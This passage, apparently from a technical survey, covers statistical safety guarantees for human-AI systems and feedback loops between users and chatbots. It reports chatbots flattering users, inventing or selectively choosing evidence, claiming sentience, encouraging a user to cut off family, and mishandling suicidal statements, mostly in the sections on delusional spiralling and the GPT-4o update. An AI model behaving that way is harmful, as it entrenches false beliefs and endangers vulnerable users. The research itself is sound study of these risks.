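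Small samples remain a problem. For 95 percent coverage, $k$ would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so the margin would have to be infinite. A finite margin requires at least 19 drivers for 95 percent coverage and 999,999 for a miss rate of one in a million.

The 80 percent is also an average over all the groups of nine drivers that the engineer might have tested. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a formula for the coverage that one particular group provides. By that formula, one group in 20 would give a margin that covers fewer than 57 percent of later drivers. With 999 drivers in each group, the 57 percent rises to 78 percent.

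All of this requires the old and new errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Errors from drivers sampled independently from one population and tested under the same conditions meet this requirement.

### When the margin changes the driver

An AI that acts on its margin can break exchangeability. Suppose the car uses a wider margin to warn earlier, which causes more false alarms, and each extra second of margin makes every driver half a second slower. The engineer measured the nine errors above before the car used any margin, then recalibrates after each round:

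| Round | Margin in use | Added delay | Drivers within the margin | Recalibrated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 s | 0.45 s | 4 of 9 | 1.35 s |
| 2 | 1.35 s | 0.68 s | 6 of 9 | 1.58 s |
| 3 | 1.58 s | 0.79 s | 7 of 9 | 1.69 s |
| Limit | 1.80 s | 0.90 s | 8 of 9 | 1.80 s |

The margin that should have covered 80 percent of drivers covers fewer than half once the car uses it. Binny and Dixit call this an *endogenous distribution shift* and propose repeated recalibration. They prove that this process settles if the combined sensitivity of the margin and the behaviour to each other is below 1, and in the example it is 0.5. If each extra second of margin made drivers a full second slower, the margin would grow forever. Even when the process settles, people face a margin that is too small in the early rounds.

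In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) show how large the loss can be. They simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, and aimed to predict a region that would contain 90 percent of the pedestrian's paths. When they calibrated the margin only once, the share of paths inside the region fell to nearly zero after the car changed its driving. When they recalibrated after each change, the share was also nearly zero in the early rounds but later recovered. This share doesn't measure collisions, and a pedestrian who leaves the region by stepping further from the car may be in less danger.

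Their repair adds an allowance for the reaction before the car changes its policy:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \rVert.$$

Here $q$ is the margin calibrated under the old policy, and the last factor is the largest change in the car's actions at any step. The constant $\beta$ limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of that change. This kept coverage at the target, and the final margin was about 44 percent wider than the one calibrated only once.

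In a second simulation, with small drones, even the standard methods kept their coverage. The other drones had learned to fly among cautious neighbours, so they hardly reacted to the change. The repair is therefore most useful where reactions are strong, but it needs a reliable value of $\beta$. For real people, $\beta$ adds a new assumption about human behaviour, and engineers would have to estimate its value from experiments like those described earlier.

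### Correct on average, but not at each moment

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method that needs no such constant, because it corrects the margin after every prediction. It computes each margin from a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, which it updates by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

The term $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise. With a target of $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size of $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045, which widens the next margin. A hit raises it by 0.005. The two balance only when there is one miss for every nine hits. The working rate can't drift far, because the margin becomes infinite at 0 and covers nothing at 1. Over $T$ predictions, the average miss rate therefore differs from the target by at most

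$$\frac{\max\{\alpha,\,1-\alpha\} + \lambda}{\lambda T} = \frac{19}{T}.$$

After 1,900 predictions, the average is within 1 percentage point of the target, however people behave and however strongly they react to the AI.

But the formula doesn't limit when the misses happen. A hundred misses in 1,000 predictions would satisfy it even if they included every emergency. As with confidence-aware prediction, the margin widens only after a miss, which may be too late. The method also aims for exactly 10 percent misses, not at most 10 percent. It keeps narrowing the margin during a long run of hits, so the margin could be at its narrowest when a reliable driver reacts late.

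A follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), derives limits for shorter periods, even when the size of the shift is unknown. Extending these limits to each moment also requires assuming that coverage changes smoothly with $\alpha_t$.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that tight control of the average can make individual predictions worse. An ideal method would have a 10 percent chance of missing on each prediction, and its total over 10,000 predictions would typically vary by about 30 misses by chance. The adaptive method in the example has to stay within 19 misses of its target, so it constantly moves the margin, even when people's behaviour isn't changing. Gui and colleagues show that this problem disappears if the permitted deviation in the average shrinks no faster than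 $1/\sqrt{T}$.

A designer can instead seek a guarantee for a whole run. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that plan from camera images by dividing the accepted chance of failure among the steps of the plan. If the designer accepts a 5 percent chance of failure over 20 steps, split equally, each step gets 0.25 percent, which requires at least 399 calibration examples. This guarantee also depends on exchangeability.

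### A robot's filter and a human reviewer

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the adaptive method in a safety filter for robots. At each step, the filter compares the latent state it predicted with the one it infers from new camera images. It uses the recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then scores an action by the lowest safety value within that radius. The filter therefore intervenes earlier when its predictions have been poor.

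The team tested the new filter on a robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful attempts under three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter prevented twice as many of the original failures as the best alternative did.

The formal result is much weaker than the experimental one. With the settings used on the real robot, it guarantees with 75 percent probability that the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction $0.45 + 17/T$ of steps. This bound covers prediction errors, not dropped tomatoes. Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee. They add that the filter itself can break exchangeability, because its recovery movements may be missing from the calibration data.

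*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses decisions that an AI can either make itself or pass to a person. Its system, CARE, learns from each human answer, which changes the AI and could invalidate an earlier calibration. CARE therefore recalibrates as it learns and gives more weight to the past cases most relevant to the new one. In theory, this keeps the chance of a wrong final decision below a chosen limit at every step, which is a stronger guarantee than one that holds only on average over the long run.

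In tests on four datasets, CARE needed 25 to 81 percent fewer human answers than other methods. With a 5 percent limit on errors, two of the results were:

| Task | Cases sent to a person, CARE | Cases sent to a person, standard conformal method | Wrong final decisions, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting workplace hazards in videos | 21.7% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Predicting dangerous driving situations | 26.6% | 50.3% | 4.4% |

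The guarantee covers the average case, so errors could still concentrate in one kind of situation. In the driving task, CARE's error rate stayed below 5 percent in all six types of situation the team examined, while the standard method's exceeded 5 percent in two. In some other tests, CARE slightly exceeded its limit, by up to 0.3 percentage points with one hate-speech detector. The experiments used approximations that the theory doesn't cover exactly.

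CARE accounts for changes in the AI but not in people. Its theory assumes that cases arrive independently from a fixed population and that the human reviewer is always right. The experiments used stored labels in place of a reviewer's answers, and in the driving task these labels came from a simulator. If real reviewers misjudged 5 percent of the driving cases they received, the overall error rate would rise from 4.4 to about 5.7 percent, which is above the limit. Reviewers might make errors more often than that if they see only the hardest cases or come to trust the AI.

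### Certificates with conditions

Bajcsy and Fisac contrast statistical assurances with "if–then" certificates, which guarantee that the system cannot fail as long as stated assumptions hold. The earlier braking example allows such a certificate because a driver who brakes hard enough within one second of the alert cannot crash.

A statistical assurance might instead be that, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 1 percent of alerts end in a crash. It needs no model of braking, but it allows some crashes and applies only to drivers and conditions like those in the trial. Even at a crash rate of 1 percent per alert, a driver who receives 100 alerts has a 63 percent chance of at least one crash, if the alerts are independent.

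Engineers can combine the two kinds of guarantee. If 300 drivers all brake hard enough within one second, the rule of three puts the share who wouldn't below about 1 percent. The certificate then bounds the crash rate at the same figure. If the manufacturer later fits better brakes, engineers can recalculate the stopping distance without a new trial, provided drivers still react the same way.

A certificate needs a limit on the error of every component, for every input that the assumptions allow. Engineers can derive this limit for brakes from physics and measurements, but for a learned model that judges whether a conversation is becoming dangerous, they know the errors only on the conversations they tried. Verifiers can check every input in a given range for a small network like those in ACAS Xu, but nobody can specify the range of conversations in which a chatbot's judgement is reliable.

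Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances from learned systems because of this lack of a clear boundary. They suggest adding methods such as conformal prediction to a safety filter. Even a very low failure rate can mean frequent harm. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and fails in one out of every million, it fails 100 times a day.

### Estimating rare failures

*Importance sampling* can reduce the number of trials by making dangerous situations more common in the test and then correcting for this. Each simulated case $x_i$ gets a weight, which is its probability in real use, $P(x_i)$, divided by its probability in the test, $Q(x_i)$:

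$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } x_i]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a hazard arises on one trip in 10,000, and the car and driver fail in 1 percent of those trips, so the overall failure rate is one in a million. A developer simulates 10,000 trips that all contain the hazard and sees about 100 failures. Each failure is weighted by 1/10,000, the hazard's frequency, so the estimated failure rate is one in a million, with a standard error of about 10 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million trips for the same precision.

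The saving depends on knowing the real probabilities. If the hazard actually arises on one trip in 2,000, the estimate is five times too low. The method also misses any failure that the test never produces. If drivers fall asleep and crash on one trip in 100,000, and no simulated driver falls asleep, the true rate is 11 times the estimate. The small standard error does not reflect this error. With a person in the loop, the weights also need the probability of each human reaction in an emergency, for which data are scarcest.

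*Adversarial search* looks for failures directly, for example by training a simulated user to cause them. It can find a failure that random testing would take millions of trials to reach, and importance sampling can then concentrate on similar cases. But like tests with deliberately difficult simulated users, it gives no failure rate by itself. The rule of three also does not apply to 10,000 unsuccessful attacks, because a better search might have succeeded on its first attempt. However, a single successful attack disproves a certificate if the simulated operator stayed within the action bound and the other assumptions held.

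## When the operator and the AI change each other over time

Most of the methods described so far treat the operator's way of responding as fixed. Engineers estimate an action bound or a failure rate once and then rely on it. But someone who uses an AI for months may adopt new beliefs, trust the AI more or get out of practice at working alone, and the AI's outputs may change in turn. The pair can then fail even though it passed its tests at launch.

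### Loop gain in beliefs

Suppose a user holds a belief more strongly than the evidence justifies. Let $h_t$ be the size of this excess in round $t$ of a conversation, and $c_t$ the strength with which the chatbot endorses the belief:

$$c_t = a\,h_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = b\,c_t.$$

The number $a$ measures how strongly the chatbot responds to the person, and $b$ how strongly the person responds to the chatbot. Each round multiplies the excess by $ab$, the *loop gain*. Over ten rounds, a passing suspicion shrinks to 35 percent of its original size if $ab = 0.9$, but grows sixfold if $ab = 1.2$. Neither a benchmark that measures only $a$ nor a study of users that measures only $b$ is enough to distinguish these cases. Unlike a pilot's oscillation, this growth doesn't require a delay, because both parties push in the same direction.

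A loop with a gain below 1 can still build up a lot of suspicion. If something outside the conversation adds one unit of suspicion every round, a loop with a gain of 0.9 levels off at ten units.

Growth also stops eventually, because a chatbot can't do more than agree completely. Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 1.2$, and the chatbot's endorsement can't exceed 1. An excess of 0.1 then grows to 1.2 over 14 rounds and stays there. This *saturation* limits the belief but doesn't remove it. If a friend talks the person's excess down to 0.3 and the conversation then continues as before, the excess climbs back to 1.2.

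Steady outside evidence works better than a single correction. If other people and everyday experience remove a quarter of the excess each round, a gain of 1.2 falls to $1.2 \times 0.75 = 0.9$, and the belief fades. If the person withdraws from others and outside evidence removes only a tenth, the gain is $1.2 \times 0.9 = 1.08$, and the belief grows again.

### A rational user who spirals

People have reported becoming certain of outlandish ideas after long chatbot conversations, a pattern researchers call *delusional spiralling*. In one case from early 2025, an accountant with no history of mental illness within weeks came to believe that the world was a false universe, and cut ties with family on the chatbot's advice. Many people blame *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth.

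Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this explanation with a mathematical model in February 2026. The user wants to know whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. In the model it is true, but the user starts at 50 percent. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. Someone who is 70 percent sure that the claim is true says so 70 percent of the time.
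2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. With probability $\pi$, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, it reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

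Each message multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. To become 99 percent sure of the falsehood, the user must receive 12 more messages supporting it than opposing it. An impartial chatbot rarely produces such a run. With a sycophantic one, if the user's current belief in the falsehood is $p$, the next message supports the falsehood with probability

$$q = \pi p + 0.4\,(1-\pi).$$

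At $\pi = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$, $q$ is 0.48, so the user is slightly more likely to move towards the truth than away from it. But one misleading message raises $p$ to 0.6 and $q$ to 0.56, so the next message will probably mislead too. At $p = 0.9$, $q$ is 0.80. Although the chatbot has no goal of convincing anyone, the simulated users split into two groups, one nearly certain of the truth and the other of the falsehood.

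Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of $\pi$. The share of users who at some point became 99 percent sure of the falsehood was close to zero with an impartial chatbot, significantly higher at $\pi = 0.1$, and 50 percent at $\pi = 1$. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users at every level of $\pi$.

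They then tried two remedies. One restricts the chatbot to true evidence, though it can still choose which piece to report. The other tells users about sycophancy, so that they estimate $\pi$ and the truth of the claim together.

| | User assumes the chatbot is impartial | User knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot may invent evidence** | Spirals rise with $\pi$, up to 50% | Much rarer, but above the impartial baseline for $\pi$ from 0.1 to 0.5 |
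| **Chatbot reports only true evidence** | Rarer, but above the baseline even at $\pi = 0.1$ | Rarer than for unaware users, but above the baseline from $\pi = 0.2$ |

True evidence can mislead because at least one of the two pieces supports the falsehood in 64 percent of rounds, and the chatbot can choose that one. When the chatbot can invent evidence, a user who is almost certain of the falsehood keeps receiving mostly confirming messages if $\pi$ is above 0.17. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence helps by raising that threshold to 0.42.

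For users who know about sycophancy, the truthful chatbot was more misleading than the one that invents evidence. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selective truths leave fewer statistical traces. Very sycophantic chatbots that invented evidence misled these users less often, because constant agreement revealed their sycophancy.

The title's claim about "ideal" reasoners needs qualification, because the high rates occur when users have a false model of the chatbot. The informed users have a correct model, so Ville's inequality, a general result in probability, limits how often they can go wrong. If they start from even odds, they can reach odds of 99 to 1 for a falsehood in at most 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. One percent of a large user base is still many people, but the risk is much smaller than 50 percent.

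The model makes other pessimistic assumptions too. It treats the chatbot as the user's only source of evidence, and it starts the user at 50 percent confidence in an outlandish idea, which is higher than most people would start. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs a surplus of 29 misleading messages instead of 12 and will seldom voice the idea at all. The right value of $\pi$ is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of 50 to 70 percent for leading models, but *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that the same research found models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7 percent of cases.

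Batista and Griffiths tested a similar mechanism on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was "all even numbers", but "increases by two" also fits. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess and a chatbot then gave them another example. Among those who received random examples of the rule, 29.5 percent found it. The rate was 5.9 percent with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, similar to the 8.4 percent with a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. People's confidence also rose about as much with the ordinary chatbot as with explicitly sycophantic ones.

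This shows that a chatbot can hold back learning through the examples it chooses. Flattery may matter less, since 11.8 percent of participants found the rule when the chatbot was told to praise them. But the task took about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the answer, so the result is weak evidence about beliefs people develop over months.

### Chat logs from people who spiralled

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) proposed that people and chatbots amplify each other's beliefs, but they tested the idea only with language models playing both the person and the chatbot. Two studies from March and April 2026 used real conversations.

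*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people. The participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, a survey asking for volunteers, and referrals by journalists. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately well with human ones.

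More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21 percent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. One participant died by suicide, and when users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in only 56 percent of cases.

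The April study, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, appears to use the same 19 people's logs, so it is not independent evidence. It estimates how much each delusional message raises the chance of further ones. In its model, a message's influence after $n$ of the affected party's turns is proportional to

$$\beta e^{-\lambda n},$$

where $\beta$ is the initial strength and $\lambda$ the rate of decay. Influences from successive messages add up. The half-life is the number of turns in which an influence halves:

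| Direction of influence | Initial strength $\beta$ | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are in log-odds, so an average of 1.09 means the chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds of another one. People had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it faded quickly, and after about two turns the chatbot's effect on the person was larger. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest overall, apparently because it kept its messages consistent with what it had already written.

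The simple loop can include this memory. If the chatbot also carries over a fraction $m$ of its previous endorsement, then $c_{t+1} = (ab + m)\,c_t$. With $ab = 0.6$ and $m = 0.5$, the total gain is 1.1, so the belief grows even though $ab$ is well below 1. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids the first mistake.

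Training may help with this. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to distinguish new evidence from reports that only repeat earlier evidence. After eight repetitions, these models' beliefs had drifted about 90 percent less than those of models with ordinary training. However, the prompts stated which reports were copies, and the tests involved no people.

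The evidence that chatbots influenced the people in Mehta's study is suggestive. A model without that influence fitted the data significantly worse, but with 390,000 messages even a small improvement is significant, and this one raised the log-likelihood by about 1 percent. The order of the messages also doesn't prove that one caused another, because a worsening illness or a change of topic could make both parties' messages more delusional. Multiplying 5.68 by 1.25 doesn't give a loop gain, because these numbers describe the odds of a label, not the strength of a belief.

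Neither study can show how often ordinary users spiral, because the researchers selected people who already had. Without a comparison group, the researchers also can't rule out that 70 percent of chatbot messages in harmless conversations would show the same signs of sycophancy.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a much broader group. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of them each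 had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Words in sentences naming the policy, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The interval around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on support could be zero. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up.

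One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added prompts about economic topics. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet were no more persuaded. A brief remark in a conversation about something else probably has little effect.

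These results are compatible with the chat logs because the two situations differ in several ways:

- **The chatbot's response to the user.** Velez's chatbot argued for a fixed position, whatever the user came to think during the eight weeks. In terms of the simple loop, the experiment measured something like $b$ and left out the $a$ that closes the loop. A sycophantic chatbot follows the user's belief and strengthens it.
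- **Exposure.** People in the covert group had about two or three relevant conversations in eight weeks. Some people in the chat logs exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months and kept returning to the subject themselves. The effect of the open conversation suggests that $b$ can be large when a conversation stays on one subject.
- **Who took part.** An average can be close to zero even if a few people change drastically. About 1,150 people in the covert group completed the final survey. Even if none of them had spiralled, which the study didn't measure, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to 0.26 percent.

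The experiment is therefore good evidence that a hidden instruction of this kind won't sway many voters, at least on one low-profile issue and with deliberately restrained messages. But a safety analysis has to include the most susceptible users, so it can't use this result as a bound on users' actions.

### Retraining on users' reactions

A slower loop runs through the developer. Users react to a chatbot, the developer trains the next version on their reactions, and users then react to that version. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse when such retraining settles down. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that people generate when they use that model. If $\ell(z, \theta)$ is the loss of model $\theta$ on a data point $z$, the average loss on data from version $t$ is

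$$L_t(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\bigl[\ell(z, \theta)\bigr],$$

and the developer's next version is the $\theta$ that makes $L_t$ smallest.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

The three constants (here $\beta$ has nothing to do with Mehta's) are:

- **$\varepsilon$, the sensitivity of the data.** It limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. If people ignore the model, $\varepsilon$ is zero.
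- **$\beta$, the smoothness of the loss.** It limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. A large value means that a small shift in the data can pull strongly on the model.
- **$\gamma$, the curvature of the loss.** It is the least curvature that the loss has anywhere. A large value holds the model firmly near its best fit.

The ratio works like a loop gain, because each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Suppose a developer sets a chatbot's agreeableness $\theta$ to the average level that users favour in their ratings. Users who are new to chatbots favour a level of 1, but people get used to agreement, so the favoured level becomes $1 + \varepsilon\theta$. With the loss $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ equal 1. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the levels of successive versions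 are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. If $\varepsilon = 0.9$, they approach 10, and if $\varepsilon = 1.2$, they grow without limit.

The process can converge on an unsafe model. A stable model best fits the reactions it produces, but those reactions may come from people it has misled. At $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the process settles on ten times the agreeableness that new users wanted.

The theorem is also hard to apply to a chatbot. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any assumption fails, and the loss of a large neural network generally doesn't have the required curvature. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes the curvature assumption but needs a stronger one about how the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data. But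 people remember earlier versions, so restoring an old model may not restore their old reactions.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how one turn of this loop can go wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

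The tests before launch had mostly looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI decided to trust the users. User approval had thus influenced both the training and the decision to launch, so the user trial was not an independent check on the training. Measuring whether users made better decisions might have revealed the problem.

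*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how training on human preferences can make a model more sycophantic. Idealised training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{wr}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $w$ is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false statement 30 percent of the time, and agreeing answers earn one point more reward than corrections. Agreement rises to 54 percent with $w = 1$ and to 76 percent with $w = 2$. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to prevent any increase.

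OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, so the episode doesn't show that retraining diverges. But the slow retraining loop can cause harm without diverging. An update that makes a chatbot one third more responsive to its users' beliefs raises a conversation's loop gain from 0.9 to 1.2, which is enough to make the conversation itself diverge.

### Reliance and skill

Users can also push chatbots towards agreeing with them by choosing which ones to use. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments from 2025 in which brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, but participants rated these chatbots more highly and were more willing to use them again. In Velez's experiment, the covert group was slightly less willing than the control group to keep using a chatbot that argued against them. Developers who compete for users may therefore end up with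 more agreeable chatbots even if they never train on ratings.

Reliance can also grow more in some people than in others. Dohnány and colleagues describe two studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy chatbot use with loneliness and emotional dependence, mostly among the most isolated participants. This association doesn't show which came first, but the most isolated participants also have the least outside evidence to lower the loop gain.

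There is less controlled evidence about skill. Neither the racing study nor the diagnostic study described earlier could establish whether assistance had changed people's underlying skill. The racing drivers also drove for only 20 minutes in total, too little time to show what months of assistance would do.

Even a modest loss of skill could invalidate a safety calculation. In the earlier braking example, a driver who reacted to an alert within 1.0 second stopped with 15 m to spare. If long reliance on the system lengthened the reaction time to 1.6 seconds, the car would need 3 m more road than it had. The manufacturer would have to measure reaction times again after months of use, including just after the assistance is switched off.
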